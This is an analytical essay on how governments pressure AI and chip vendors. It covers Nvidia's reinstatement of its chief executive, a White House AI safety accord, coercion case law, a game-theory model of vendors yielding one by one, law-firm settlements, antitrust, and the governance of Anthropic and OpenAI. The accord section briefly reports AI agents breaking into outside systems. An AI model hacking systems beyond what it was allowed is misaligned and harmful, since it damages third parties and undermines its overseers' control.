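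Jensen Huang offered to return as Nvidia's CEO on 17 November. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, answered within hours that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", quoted in NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). The board had already hired a search firm, according to PTI's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan*. It reinstated Huang six days later.

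Nvidia said in a short announcement that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang after talks that satisfied them about his candour. It said they had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no risk to national security. The company did not say who had provided the input or whether anyone had asked for the reinstatement.

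Trump was much less discreet, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do," according to an Associated Press report carried by WSB Radio. He would not say whether he had called into the board's meeting. He also said that the government had no reason to consider Huang's return a security risk, and that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

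Most of the other details come from unnamed people. Haberman, Swan and Barnes report in *Trump wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia* that Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. The directors needed an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and a statement that he faced no criminal charges, and Vance obtained both. A Wall Street Journal account in Mint, *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*, adds that Attorney General Todd Blanche had told Trump and Vance on Saturday 21 November that Huang was neither a target nor a subject of any Justice Department investigation. The board spent hours with Huang on Sunday, and Nvidia announced his return before the markets opened on Monday.

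The accounts conflict over who else took part. According to Business Standard, the commerce and treasury secretaries, Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent, helped persuade the board. DNA India's *Did Donald Trump's move to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*, which summarises reporting by CBS News, says that Lutnick was not involved in the weekend effort and that Bessent was worried about Huang's return. It also says that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took no part in the discussions, although he was examining Huang's contacts with Alice Huang. But Trump told the *New York Times* that he had consulted Clayton. The board relied on what the government told it about national security, so it matters whether the officials who knew most about the intelligence agreed.

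*Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites the Journal for a more serious claim, that Trump assured the board his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang. That would mean trading law enforcement for a corporate appointment. The other accounts describe narrower assurances about what the government knew about Huang himself, which any board would want to find out before rehiring him. The government also did not drop the wider case. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation of the company continued.

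The directors also had commercial reasons to change their minds. Nvidia's shares had fallen by roughly 30 per cent since Huang resigned, and more than 198,000 people had signed a petition for his return, including over 10,000 who said they worked at Nvidia. Trump told the Journal that he might have failed earlier, because the climate became "more and more right" as the shares fell. Haberman and her colleagues say it is unclear how much pressure he needed to apply. He may have needed very little, even leaving aside the disputed reports about the Defense Production Act, since Nvidia relied on his administration for export licences and the securities regulator was already investigating the company.

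### Reasons for and against the intervention

The administration's main reason was the economy. Trump regards the construction of data centres as a driver of growth, and the fall in Nvidia's shares had dragged down the whole market. The S&P 500 index rose 4.7 per cent on the day Huang returned. Trump also feared that a Chinese company would hire Huang, citing "the vast amount of knowledge in his brain". Officials valued Huang's support for open-weight models as a counterweight to the few companies that keep their models closed. Trump and Vance also concluded that his return would give the United States the most leverage over how advanced chips are developed and exported, according to an official cited in Dnews' *WSJ*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. A government competing with China would want that leverage, but it could also use it for other purposes.

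Critics from both parties objected that Trump had vouched for Huang before investigators had finished. Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House and an ally of Trump, questioned whether it was wise to put Huang back in charge. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, thought the administration wanted AI shares to keep rising long enough to take credit for it. Trump's Nvidia holdings, which the White House says others manage, were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. Huang had donated to the president's new ballroom.

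At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that after he resigned, Trump called him twice and said he would be delighted if Huang came back. Huang did not believe Trump expected anything in return, according to Reuters' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Even if Huang is right, a chief executive who owes his job partly to the president may find it harder to refuse him later. Senators plan to subpoena Nvidia's directors, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, and sworn testimony could establish what the administration promised.

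None of this amounts to capture. The board refused publicly at first and suffered no known penalty for it, and the president's worry about a falling market would be enough to explain his conduct. But the heads of AI vendors will have noticed that Trump has now taken a public position on who should run two major American chip companies. In 2025 he called for Intel's chief executive to resign.

### The White House Accord

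On 29 September 2026, two months before Huang's return, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the one-page text. Each company promised four layers of control:

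- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

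*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet to set standards, and the text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks describes the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls it only "a start". The White House stayed involved, and in December it agreed with the six companies on common deadlines for the audits and controls.

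President Biden had also preferred voluntary promises at first. In July 2023, seven AI companies made safety commitments to him, including outside testing before release. A year later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced another company's commitment.

Such promises can protect the public from accidents. An outside auditor may find a fault that the company's own staff missed, and a director who has read the auditor's report cannot easily claim ignorance. The promises offer less protection against a faction. Their stated aim is that the technology "behaves as intended", and a model that a vendor had altered at an official's request would pass that test. The auditors report to a committee of the board, so outsiders might never hear of the alteration.

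The accord also gives officials a channel to all six companies, through which they can make one request of everyone at once, backed by the prospect of legislation. A broken promise could give officials further leverage, because the Federal Trade Commission, which already had an inquiry open into AI developers, can treat a false public commitment as deception. Joint meetings help the vendors in one way, because an executive who objects in front of the other five lets them know that somebody has refused. The German steel producers did not know this when each received Göring's telegram separately. The accord does protect the public, and nothing known so far shows officials using the channel for anything except safety.

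### When persuasion becomes coercion

American courts let officials argue with companies, criticise them and ask them for things. But officials violate the First Amendment when they threaten government action to make a company suppress speech the officials dislike.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A policeman then visited to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor withdrew the books, although no court had found them obscene. The commission argued that it had only given advice, but the Supreme Court ruled against it by eight votes to one, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threat to prosecute them.

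The Supreme Court applied the same principle to financial regulation in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's insurance and banking regulator, urged companies to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also met privately with executives of the insurer Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if proven, was unlawful coercion. Lloyd's could have heard a threat or an inducement, and the Court said that "either of those can be coercive". Vullo had a legitimate concern, because some of the NRA's insurance products broke New York law, but she could not use her enforcement powers to punish the group's advocacy.

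Lower courts commonly weigh an official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether anyone mentioned consequences. A promise to go easy on Nvidia would resemble the offer to Lloyd's. But these cases are about protecting speech, and choosing a chief executive is not obviously speech. A vendor pressed to hand over model weights might likewise need a different legal argument.

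### Why so few people sue

The company that received the demand has the best evidence, but once it complies it has little reason to sue. It has avoided the penalty, still needs the official's goodwill and would have to admit in public that it gave in. In *Bantam Books* the publishers sued rather than the distributor, which had much less to lose from dropping a few titles. Even a company that sues and wins may not be compensated. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

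Everyone else has to prove standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how difficult this is. Biden administration officials, who believed that vaccine misinformation was causing deaths, had pressed social media companies for months to remove false claims about Covid-19 and elections. Some of their messages were angry, and the White House publicly discussed reviewing the companies' legal protections. Two states and five social media users sued.

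The Supreme Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had begun removing such posts before much of the pressure, and they often used their own judgement afterwards. The users could not show that a particular official had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, or would probably do so again. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought one user had shown enough, and warned that a subtle enough pressure campaign might now escape review.

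The platforms themselves never sued. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to a House committee that the administration had "repeatedly pressured" his company in 2021 and that he regretted not being more outspoken. He also wrote that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own, which makes it hard to prove that the pressure caused the removals.

Officials who publicly take credit for pressuring a company can make it easier to sue over that pressure. In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after she demanded it. She argued that the app endangered the agents. Apple did not sue, but the app's developer did that December, and he could cite Bondi's statement as evidence that her demand had caused the removal.

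Trump's boasts about Nvidia are just as explicit, but it is unclear who could use them in court. The shares rose by more than 31 per cent on the day of the reinstatement, so shareholders would struggle to show a loss. People who used a model that had been quietly changed to favour the government would have an even weaker case, because vendors retrain their models often and for many reasons, and a user who noticed a different answer could not tell whether an official had asked for it.

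## Why vendors facing the same demand give in one by one

Vendors watch one another when deciding whether to give in. An executive who would refuse alongside three rivals may accept if she expects them to accept. Similarly, the German steel producers dropped their joint memorandum in 1937 after each received a separate warning. The formula for a shared lever leaves out this influence because it treats vendors' decisions as independent whenever the lever fails.

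### A game with two vendors

Suppose a government makes the same demand of two vendors, which must answer at the same time. A vendor that accepts loses 4 units in staff, reputation or control over its product. If both refuse, each loses only 2, since the government cannot easily do without both. A vendor that refuses alone loses 10, because its rival takes the business and officials can concentrate on punishing one company.

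| Vendor's choice | If the rival refuses | If the rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | −2 | −10 |
| Accept | −4 | −4 |
| Accept, when a sole acceptor wins a contract worth 3 | −1 | −4 |

Without the contract, the game has two stable outcomes, in which neither vendor can do better by changing only its own answer. If both refuse, each loses 2 and would lose 4 by switching. If both accept, each loses 4 and would lose 10 by switching. Both prefer joint refusal, but refusing is the better choice only for a vendor that is confident the other will refuse too. If *p* is the chance that the rival refuses, a vendor that refuses loses 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 4 only when *p* is above 0.75. With three rivals, if even one accepting would leave the refuser exposed, the vendor must think each of them about 91 per cent likely to refuse.

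Openness solves this version of the problem. If one vendor refuses publicly before the other answers, the other does best by refusing too.

If the government now offers a contract worth 3 to a vendor that accepts alone, that vendor loses only 4 − 3 = 1, less than the 2 it would lose if both refused. Accepting is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both accept and each loses 4 instead of 2. Announcing a refusal first no longer helps, because the rival would take the contract. The government doesn't have to pay for the contract, because neither vendor accepted alone.

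Vendors can sustain a joint refusal if they expect the demand to be repeated. Suppose each vendor refuses until the other gives in, then accepts every later demand. Suppose also that a vendor that gives in first gains 1 today but loses 2 each time the demand returns. It will keep refusing if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But repetition may not protect against a faction that needs to succeed only once, such as one that wants model weights or help in the week before an election.

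### Rulers, merchants and bribed committees

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models a similar problem, in which citizens must coordinate to defend their rights. In the basic model, a ruler faces two groups and needs the support of at least one. Each group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. The ruler can therefore take from one group and share some of the gains with the other, which then has little reason to help the victim resist. The groups may also disagree about what counts as an abuse. Weingast's remedy is a set of limits that both groups recognise in advance, such as those in the constitutional settlement after England's revolution of 1688, so that each expects the other to act if the ruler crosses them.

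AI vendors are in a weaker position than Weingast's citizens. If they all refused, a president would lose their models and keep his office.

Medieval merchants are a closer comparison because, like AI vendors, they could only withhold business. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds arose partly to stop the rulers of trading cities from abusing foreign traders. Their model assumes that a ruler values future taxes, can mistreat some merchants while protecting others, and has no reason to fear a military response. Once a city has many merchants, losing one barely reduces the ruler's tax revenue, so only a boycott by most of them deters him.

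Greif's later chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* describes such a boycott. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on Jewish traders from 5 to 10 per cent. They took their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the increase. Abuse that targeted only some merchants was harder to answer. Two attacks on the Genoese quarter of Constantinople left the other Italian merchants unharmed, so they had less reason to respond.

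A boycott also tempts merchants to break it. As trade shrinks, each remaining merchant becomes more valuable to the ruler, who can then credibly promise to treat a boycott-breaker well. Greif concludes that a guild had to both call the boycott and punish members who ignored it. The Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, did this in 1358, when it stopped trade with Flanders and threatened to expel any town that disobeyed.

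von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, disagree about the need for punishment. They point out that merchants commonly demanded compensation from the ruler for those he had wronged, and show in a formal model that such demands could remove the incentive to break a boycott. In an earlier version, *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011), they found that a guild did need to restrict its membership. Either way, the guilds had an advantage that American vendors lack, since they had their headquarters outside the ruler's territory.

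The contract for a sole acceptor resembles one that *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) analyses for committees. Suppose three members vote by majority on a proposal that would cost each of them $1. An outsider promises each member slightly more than $1 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, and a token sum for a yes vote that does not. Each member is then better off voting yes, whatever the others do. If the other two split, the larger payment covers the member's loss. If they agree, the member's vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting yes earns the token sum. All three therefore vote yes and the proposal passes. Because no single vote was decisive, the outsider pays only the three token sums.

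The result assumes that the outsider can see how members voted and pay differently for decisive votes, that members believe the promise, and that they make no binding agreement among themselves. A government usually knows which vendors have signed, and in procurement it can promise a large reward to whichever company replaces a refuser. But a majority of vendors cannot bind the rest as a committee majority can, and a government that wants several models has to pay for several contracts.

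### Anthropic's rivals in February and March 2026

The Department of War wanted the same "all lawful uses" clause from four model developers. By mid-February, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to relax their usual limits for unclassified work. xAI had also accepted the clause for classified systems by the time Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, and it is not known to have kept any limits of its own.

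Anthropic could not check Hegseth's claim that no other vendor had raised the same concerns, because each company was negotiating privately. Two days after the meeting, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that his company had the same two limits. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed an open letter accusing the department of playing on each company's fear that another would give in. They wrote that this could work only while the companies did not know each other's positions, which is almost exactly the situation in the first version of the game.

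OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that the Pentagon had accepted "functionally identical conditions" to those it had just rejected from Anthropic, and that it had not yet signed a formal contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the published contract language allows "all lawful purposes". It forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law or department policy already requires human control, whereas Anthropic's ban did not depend on what the law required.

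On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. They also agreed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change later. But in the published excerpts, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a specific date, and it is unclear how a court would read the rest.

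OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It would supply the model only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. These measures could let OpenAI detect forbidden uses, which Anthropic could not do with the military's version of Claude.

Google followed in late April, after more than 600 of its employees urged it to refuse classified work. According to press accounts, the terms allow "any lawful government purpose". The terms reportedly state that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but give Google no veto over lawful operations.

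Anthropic's rivals gave it some support. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply-chain-risk designation, asked it to offer every developer the same terms and urged it to settle with Anthropic. Microsoft supported Anthropic in court, as did 38 employees of major AI companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also heard from trade associations of government contractors, whose members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. OpenAI, Google and xAI are not known to have joined the case as companies.

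The two companies with the most similar limits had little trust in each other. In a memo to staff on 27 February, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused it of lying about the deal. The memo leaked within a week, and he apologised for its tone. Altman conceded that the timing of the agreement had looked opportunistic.

The episode fits the game only partly. The department rewarded a rival within hours of punishing Anthropic for refusing, and it had told Anthropic that the other vendors were compliant. But there is no evidence that OpenAI signed because it expected everyone else to. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute and thought its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's. Refusing alone also had benefits that the game leaves out. That weekend, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

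### Nine law firms that settled and four that sued

In the spring of 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against five large American law firms, most of which had ties to his opponents or to investigations of him. The International Bar Association's *US presidency* reports that the administration accused firms of discriminatory hiring and of "weaponising" the legal system. The orders restricted lawyers' access to federal buildings and officials and suspended their security clearances. The Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports that they also made government contractors disclose whether they used the firms. This gave clients a reason to leave. Hegseth later ordered the same kind of secondary boycott against Anthropic.

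Perkins Coie sued first. Paul Weiss, which received its order on 14 March, settled within a week and promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told colleagues that he had hoped other firms would support it, but that some had instead tried to poach its clients and lawyers.

By 11 April eight more firms had settled before receiving any order, and the nine that had settled had together promised about $940 million of free legal work. Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey joined Perkins Coie in suing. Covington & Burling, the target of a narrower memorandum in February, did not publicly settle or sue.

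Four of the five firms with an order against them fought, while the eight that settled in advance had not yet lost anything. The difference makes sense if a firm is most willing to settle while it can still avoid the penalty. Many of the firms that settled also earned most of their income from mergers and other corporate work, and their clients needed government approvals.

Refusing did firms less harm than those that settled had feared. Judges blocked most of each order within days, and all four firms that refused had won in the district courts by the end of June 2025 (States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*). The Justice Department appealed, moved to drop the appeals in March 2026 and almost immediately decided to continue them. At the hearing in May, it argued that the First Amendment does not protect a firm's business relationships, but the judges were sceptical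 (Reuters' *US appeals court questions Trump’s push to punish major law firms*, 2026). The department also claimed that no court could review a decision to withdraw a security clearance, even if it was withdrawn because somebody had refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*). The appeals court had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when Simson's *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (2026) reported speculation about a further appeal.

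The firms that settled have not obviously suffered either. In *paul weiss*, a hostile commentary from July 2026, Masnick relays another legal writer's view that things had not turned out badly for them. He says it is unclear how much of the promised work they have done, and notes that the largest firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration. If the orders caused that absence, the government influenced firms it never named. More may emerge about the deals, since a judge has ordered the White House to hand over its records of them (Knezevich 2026, *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*).

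More than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie in April 2025, but none of the 20 largest by revenue did. The firms most able to help apparently also had the most to lose.

### Yahoo's secret case

Unlike the law firms, which could see one another's decisions, Yahoo's rivals could not see how it responded to surveillance orders in 2007. The Protect America Act, which Congress passed that August, let the government make companies help monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Yahoo received its orders that autumn and refused to comply, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

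The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled against Yahoo in secret in April 2008. The government then sought a daily fine that would have doubled every week, reaching a total of about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo began to comply in May while it appealed, and lost the appeal in August.

A redacted version of the appeal ruling appeared in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. Other companies could then learn that a provider had fought and lost, but it was too late to support it. Apple's rivals, by contrast, could back its fight with the FBI because it was public. The secrecy had a serious purpose, and a judge heard Yahoo's objection before it had to comply. But it kept vendors from seeing another vendor refuse and following its example, which is the easiest way to reach joint refusal in the game. It also let a company comply quietly without losing its customers' trust.

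### When refusing together breaks antitrust law

American antitrust law makes it risky for vendors to resist together by agreeing on what they will refuse. The leading case is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In September 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people accused of crimes, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave way within about two weeks. The lawyers argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Supreme Court held that they had fixed prices, and that the Federal Trade Commission did not have to prove they had the market power to do harm. Three justices would have required such proof, because a boycott can also be a form of political expression.

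In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court had protected a boycott of white merchants by black residents of a Mississippi county. It distinguished the lawyers' case because the residents wanted equal treatment from merchants and local officials, while the lawyers wanted higher pay for themselves.

AI vendors that jointly refused to help spy on political opponents would have a good argument that they resembled the Mississippi residents, because they would be giving up revenue for a principle. But they would also be competitors withholding a product from a buyer, which looks much more like the lawyers' boycott. No court has decided a case like this, but the vendors' argument would weaken if they discussed prices or if their shared limits happened to keep out a new competitor.

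Antitrust law still leaves vendors several safe ways to respond. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. They may also support one another in court. Each vendor may refuse the demand on its own, even knowing that others have refused, as long as they have no agreement.

The executive branch enforces antitrust law, so a faction that controlled the executive branch could investigate the vendors for jointly refusing its demand. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would protect them, but officials in the same branch would have to approve it.

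### Ways to keep a joint refusal together

Vendors could publish the same limits, ideally drafted by an outside body. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) connects collective punishment to a shared standard of what counts as a violation. In the game without a contract, such limits could raise each vendor's confidence in the others above the 75 per cent it needs. The wording would have to be precise. OpenAI and Anthropic both opposed "mass domestic surveillance" in February 2026 but disagreed about whether the same contract language would prevent it. Even precise limits would not stop a vendor from giving in for a large enough contract.

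Mutual legal support reduces how much a vendor loses by refusing alone. If that loss fell from 10 to 3 in the game with the contract, a vendor whose rival had accepted would do better to refuse, since it would lose 4 by accepting. Joint refusal would still fail because one vendor would take the contract, but the other would hold out. A single holdout doesn't help if a faction needs only one model, but it protects any check that the faction can defeat only by controlling every vendor. This is roughly what happened in 2026, when Anthropic held out with help in court while its rivals signed.

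Each vendor could also adopt the medieval merchants' demand for compensation and sign no new contracts until the government lifted its penalties on a company that had refused its demand. OpenAI asked the department to settle with Anthropic but signed without waiting for a settlement. A company may set such a condition alone, but several companies that agreed to set it together would risk an antitrust case.

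Another remedy is a pledge that takes effect only when enough vendors have joined. Some American states have joined a compact on presidential elections that will bind them only once its members control a majority of the electoral votes. A vendor that signed early would not have to refuse alone. An outside body could also keep the names secret until enough had signed, so that officials could not single out the first few. In the game, the penalty for breaking the pledge would have to exceed 1, the amount a vendor gains by taking the contract. Because the pledge would be an agreement among competitors, it carries the most antitrust risk of these remedies.

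Congress could remove most of the problem by writing the limits into law. If a statute barred the Department of War from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "all lawful uses" would no longer include such surveillance, and no company could lawfully win a contract by offering it. Vendors can lobby together for such a law without risking antitrust liability. Government lawyers could still reinterpret the limit, and Congress could repeal it.

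## Whether public benefit charters and mission trusts help a vendor resist the state

Some vendors have tried to protect their purpose through their legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Each has also given a separate body the power to choose directors. The people who designed these arrangements were mostly worried about investors. A government can pressure a company in other ways, and it can use some of them on the trustees and directors themselves.

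### What Delaware law asks of a PBC

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares, describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

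The statute gives directors wide discretion. A court will treat them as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit, so if a vendor let the police use its model to spy on a journalist, she could not sue the board for neglecting the company's public purpose.

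Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore greatly lowered the threshold. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 2 per cent stake would have been worth about $22 billion. Now anyone with roughly 24,000 shares qualifies. A stockholder could sue because the company gave in to the state or because it refused to, and the same lenient standard would make either case hard to win.

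A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it has to publish the report only if its certificate or bylaws require that. It has also become easier to stop being a PBC. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still required two-thirds of the shares to approve dropping the status. The legislature removed that requirement in 2020, so an ordinary majority is now enough unless the company's certificate sets a higher bar.

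### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Stockholders normally elect a PBC's directors, so they can vote out a board that gives up too much profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust to counter this. The trust holds a Class T share, which has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. That majority is four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can elect directors who will.

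*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), an article by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement for Anthropic, describes its terms. The trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware allows to serve an aim instead of named beneficiaries. It has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information, but it may withhold some, including confidential information about customers. The company can go to court to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

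The trustees and stockholders can change the trust by agreement. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change it without the trustees' consent, to guard against trustees who behave badly. The lawyers wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the company needed a firmer commitment.

The listing gave the founders a special share, Class F, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The seven founders have one vote each and decide by majority how to cast the share's votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that they own only about 10 per cent of the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, concludes that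 the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will become the stronger party only once enough founders have left.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Newer trustees include Richard Fontaine, the head of a Washington security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Anthropic says neither has a financial stake in the company. The seven directors named in Anthropic's announcements are Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi, the software executive Jay Kreps, Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Liddell worked in the White House during Trump's first term, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. They made up the board's safety and risk committee in October, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

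### The OpenAI Foundation and xAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In a restructuring completed in October 2025, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the new OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Later investments will have diluted the stake, but the foundation has separate rights to appoint and remove the company's directors. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company board they were responsible for supervising.

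The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. OpenAI made several commitments to them in exchange for their agreement not to object. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The foundation had a year to find at least one more director from outside that board. OpenAI also promised to give notice of significant changes to its governance.

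These commitments might not cover a government demand. Officials who want to use an existing model for surveillance are not asking for a new release, and the company could argue that their request concerns civil liberties rather than safety.

In 2023 Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. By May 2024 it had dropped the status, and its public purpose with it. Hardly anyone noticed until CNBC found the change in state records in August 2025. Nobody has produced evidence that officials asked for the change. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation that listed its shares in June 2026.

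### Where the forms help and where they fail

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can openly turn down a profitable contract on principle. Directors of an ordinary corporation can usually turn it down too, because Delaware courts rarely second-guess a business decision that has some commercial reason behind it, such as keeping engineers who would otherwise quit. PBC status matters when directors have no commercial reason to offer. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled that Craigslist, an ordinary corporation that ran a classified-advertising site, could not use a takeover defence to protect its culture of public service at its stockholders' expense. A PBC's board could openly defend using one for that purpose.

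But the balancing duty also lets a board give in. If officials threatened to blacklist a vendor, its board could accept their demand and argue that refusing could have hurt stockholders, staff and customers, and that a bankrupt company cannot carry out its mission. This defense would be weaker if the directors had given in to avoid being prosecuted themselves, because the statute protects only disinterested decisions. Even then, a stockholder would have to learn of the threat and want to sue over a decision that had probably raised the share price.

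Control of the votes helps more when a faction tries to take over a company through a friendly buyer. Pavel Durov lost VKontakte after other shareholders sold to people with connections to the Kremlin. At Anthropic, no buyer could win control by collecting ordinary shares. The company warns in its prospectus that its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This protection lasts only as long as the people who control the special shares remain free to use them. A faction that could intimidate four of the seven founders would control the founders' share.

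The trust could in principle act as a second barrier. If the chief executive gave in to a faction, the trustees could replace four directors, and the new majority could appoint a chief executive who would refuse. But the trustees might not find out, because a secret contract with an intelligence agency is confidential customer information, which the 2023 terms let the company withhold from them. The faction could also put pressure on the trustees. If they decide by majority, it would need three of the five. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so those three could replace the other two within a year.

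Even a board with clear legal authority may be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable shares, and that two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt if they removed a popular chief executive for cooperating with a government, though employees who opposed the cooperation might support the trustees.

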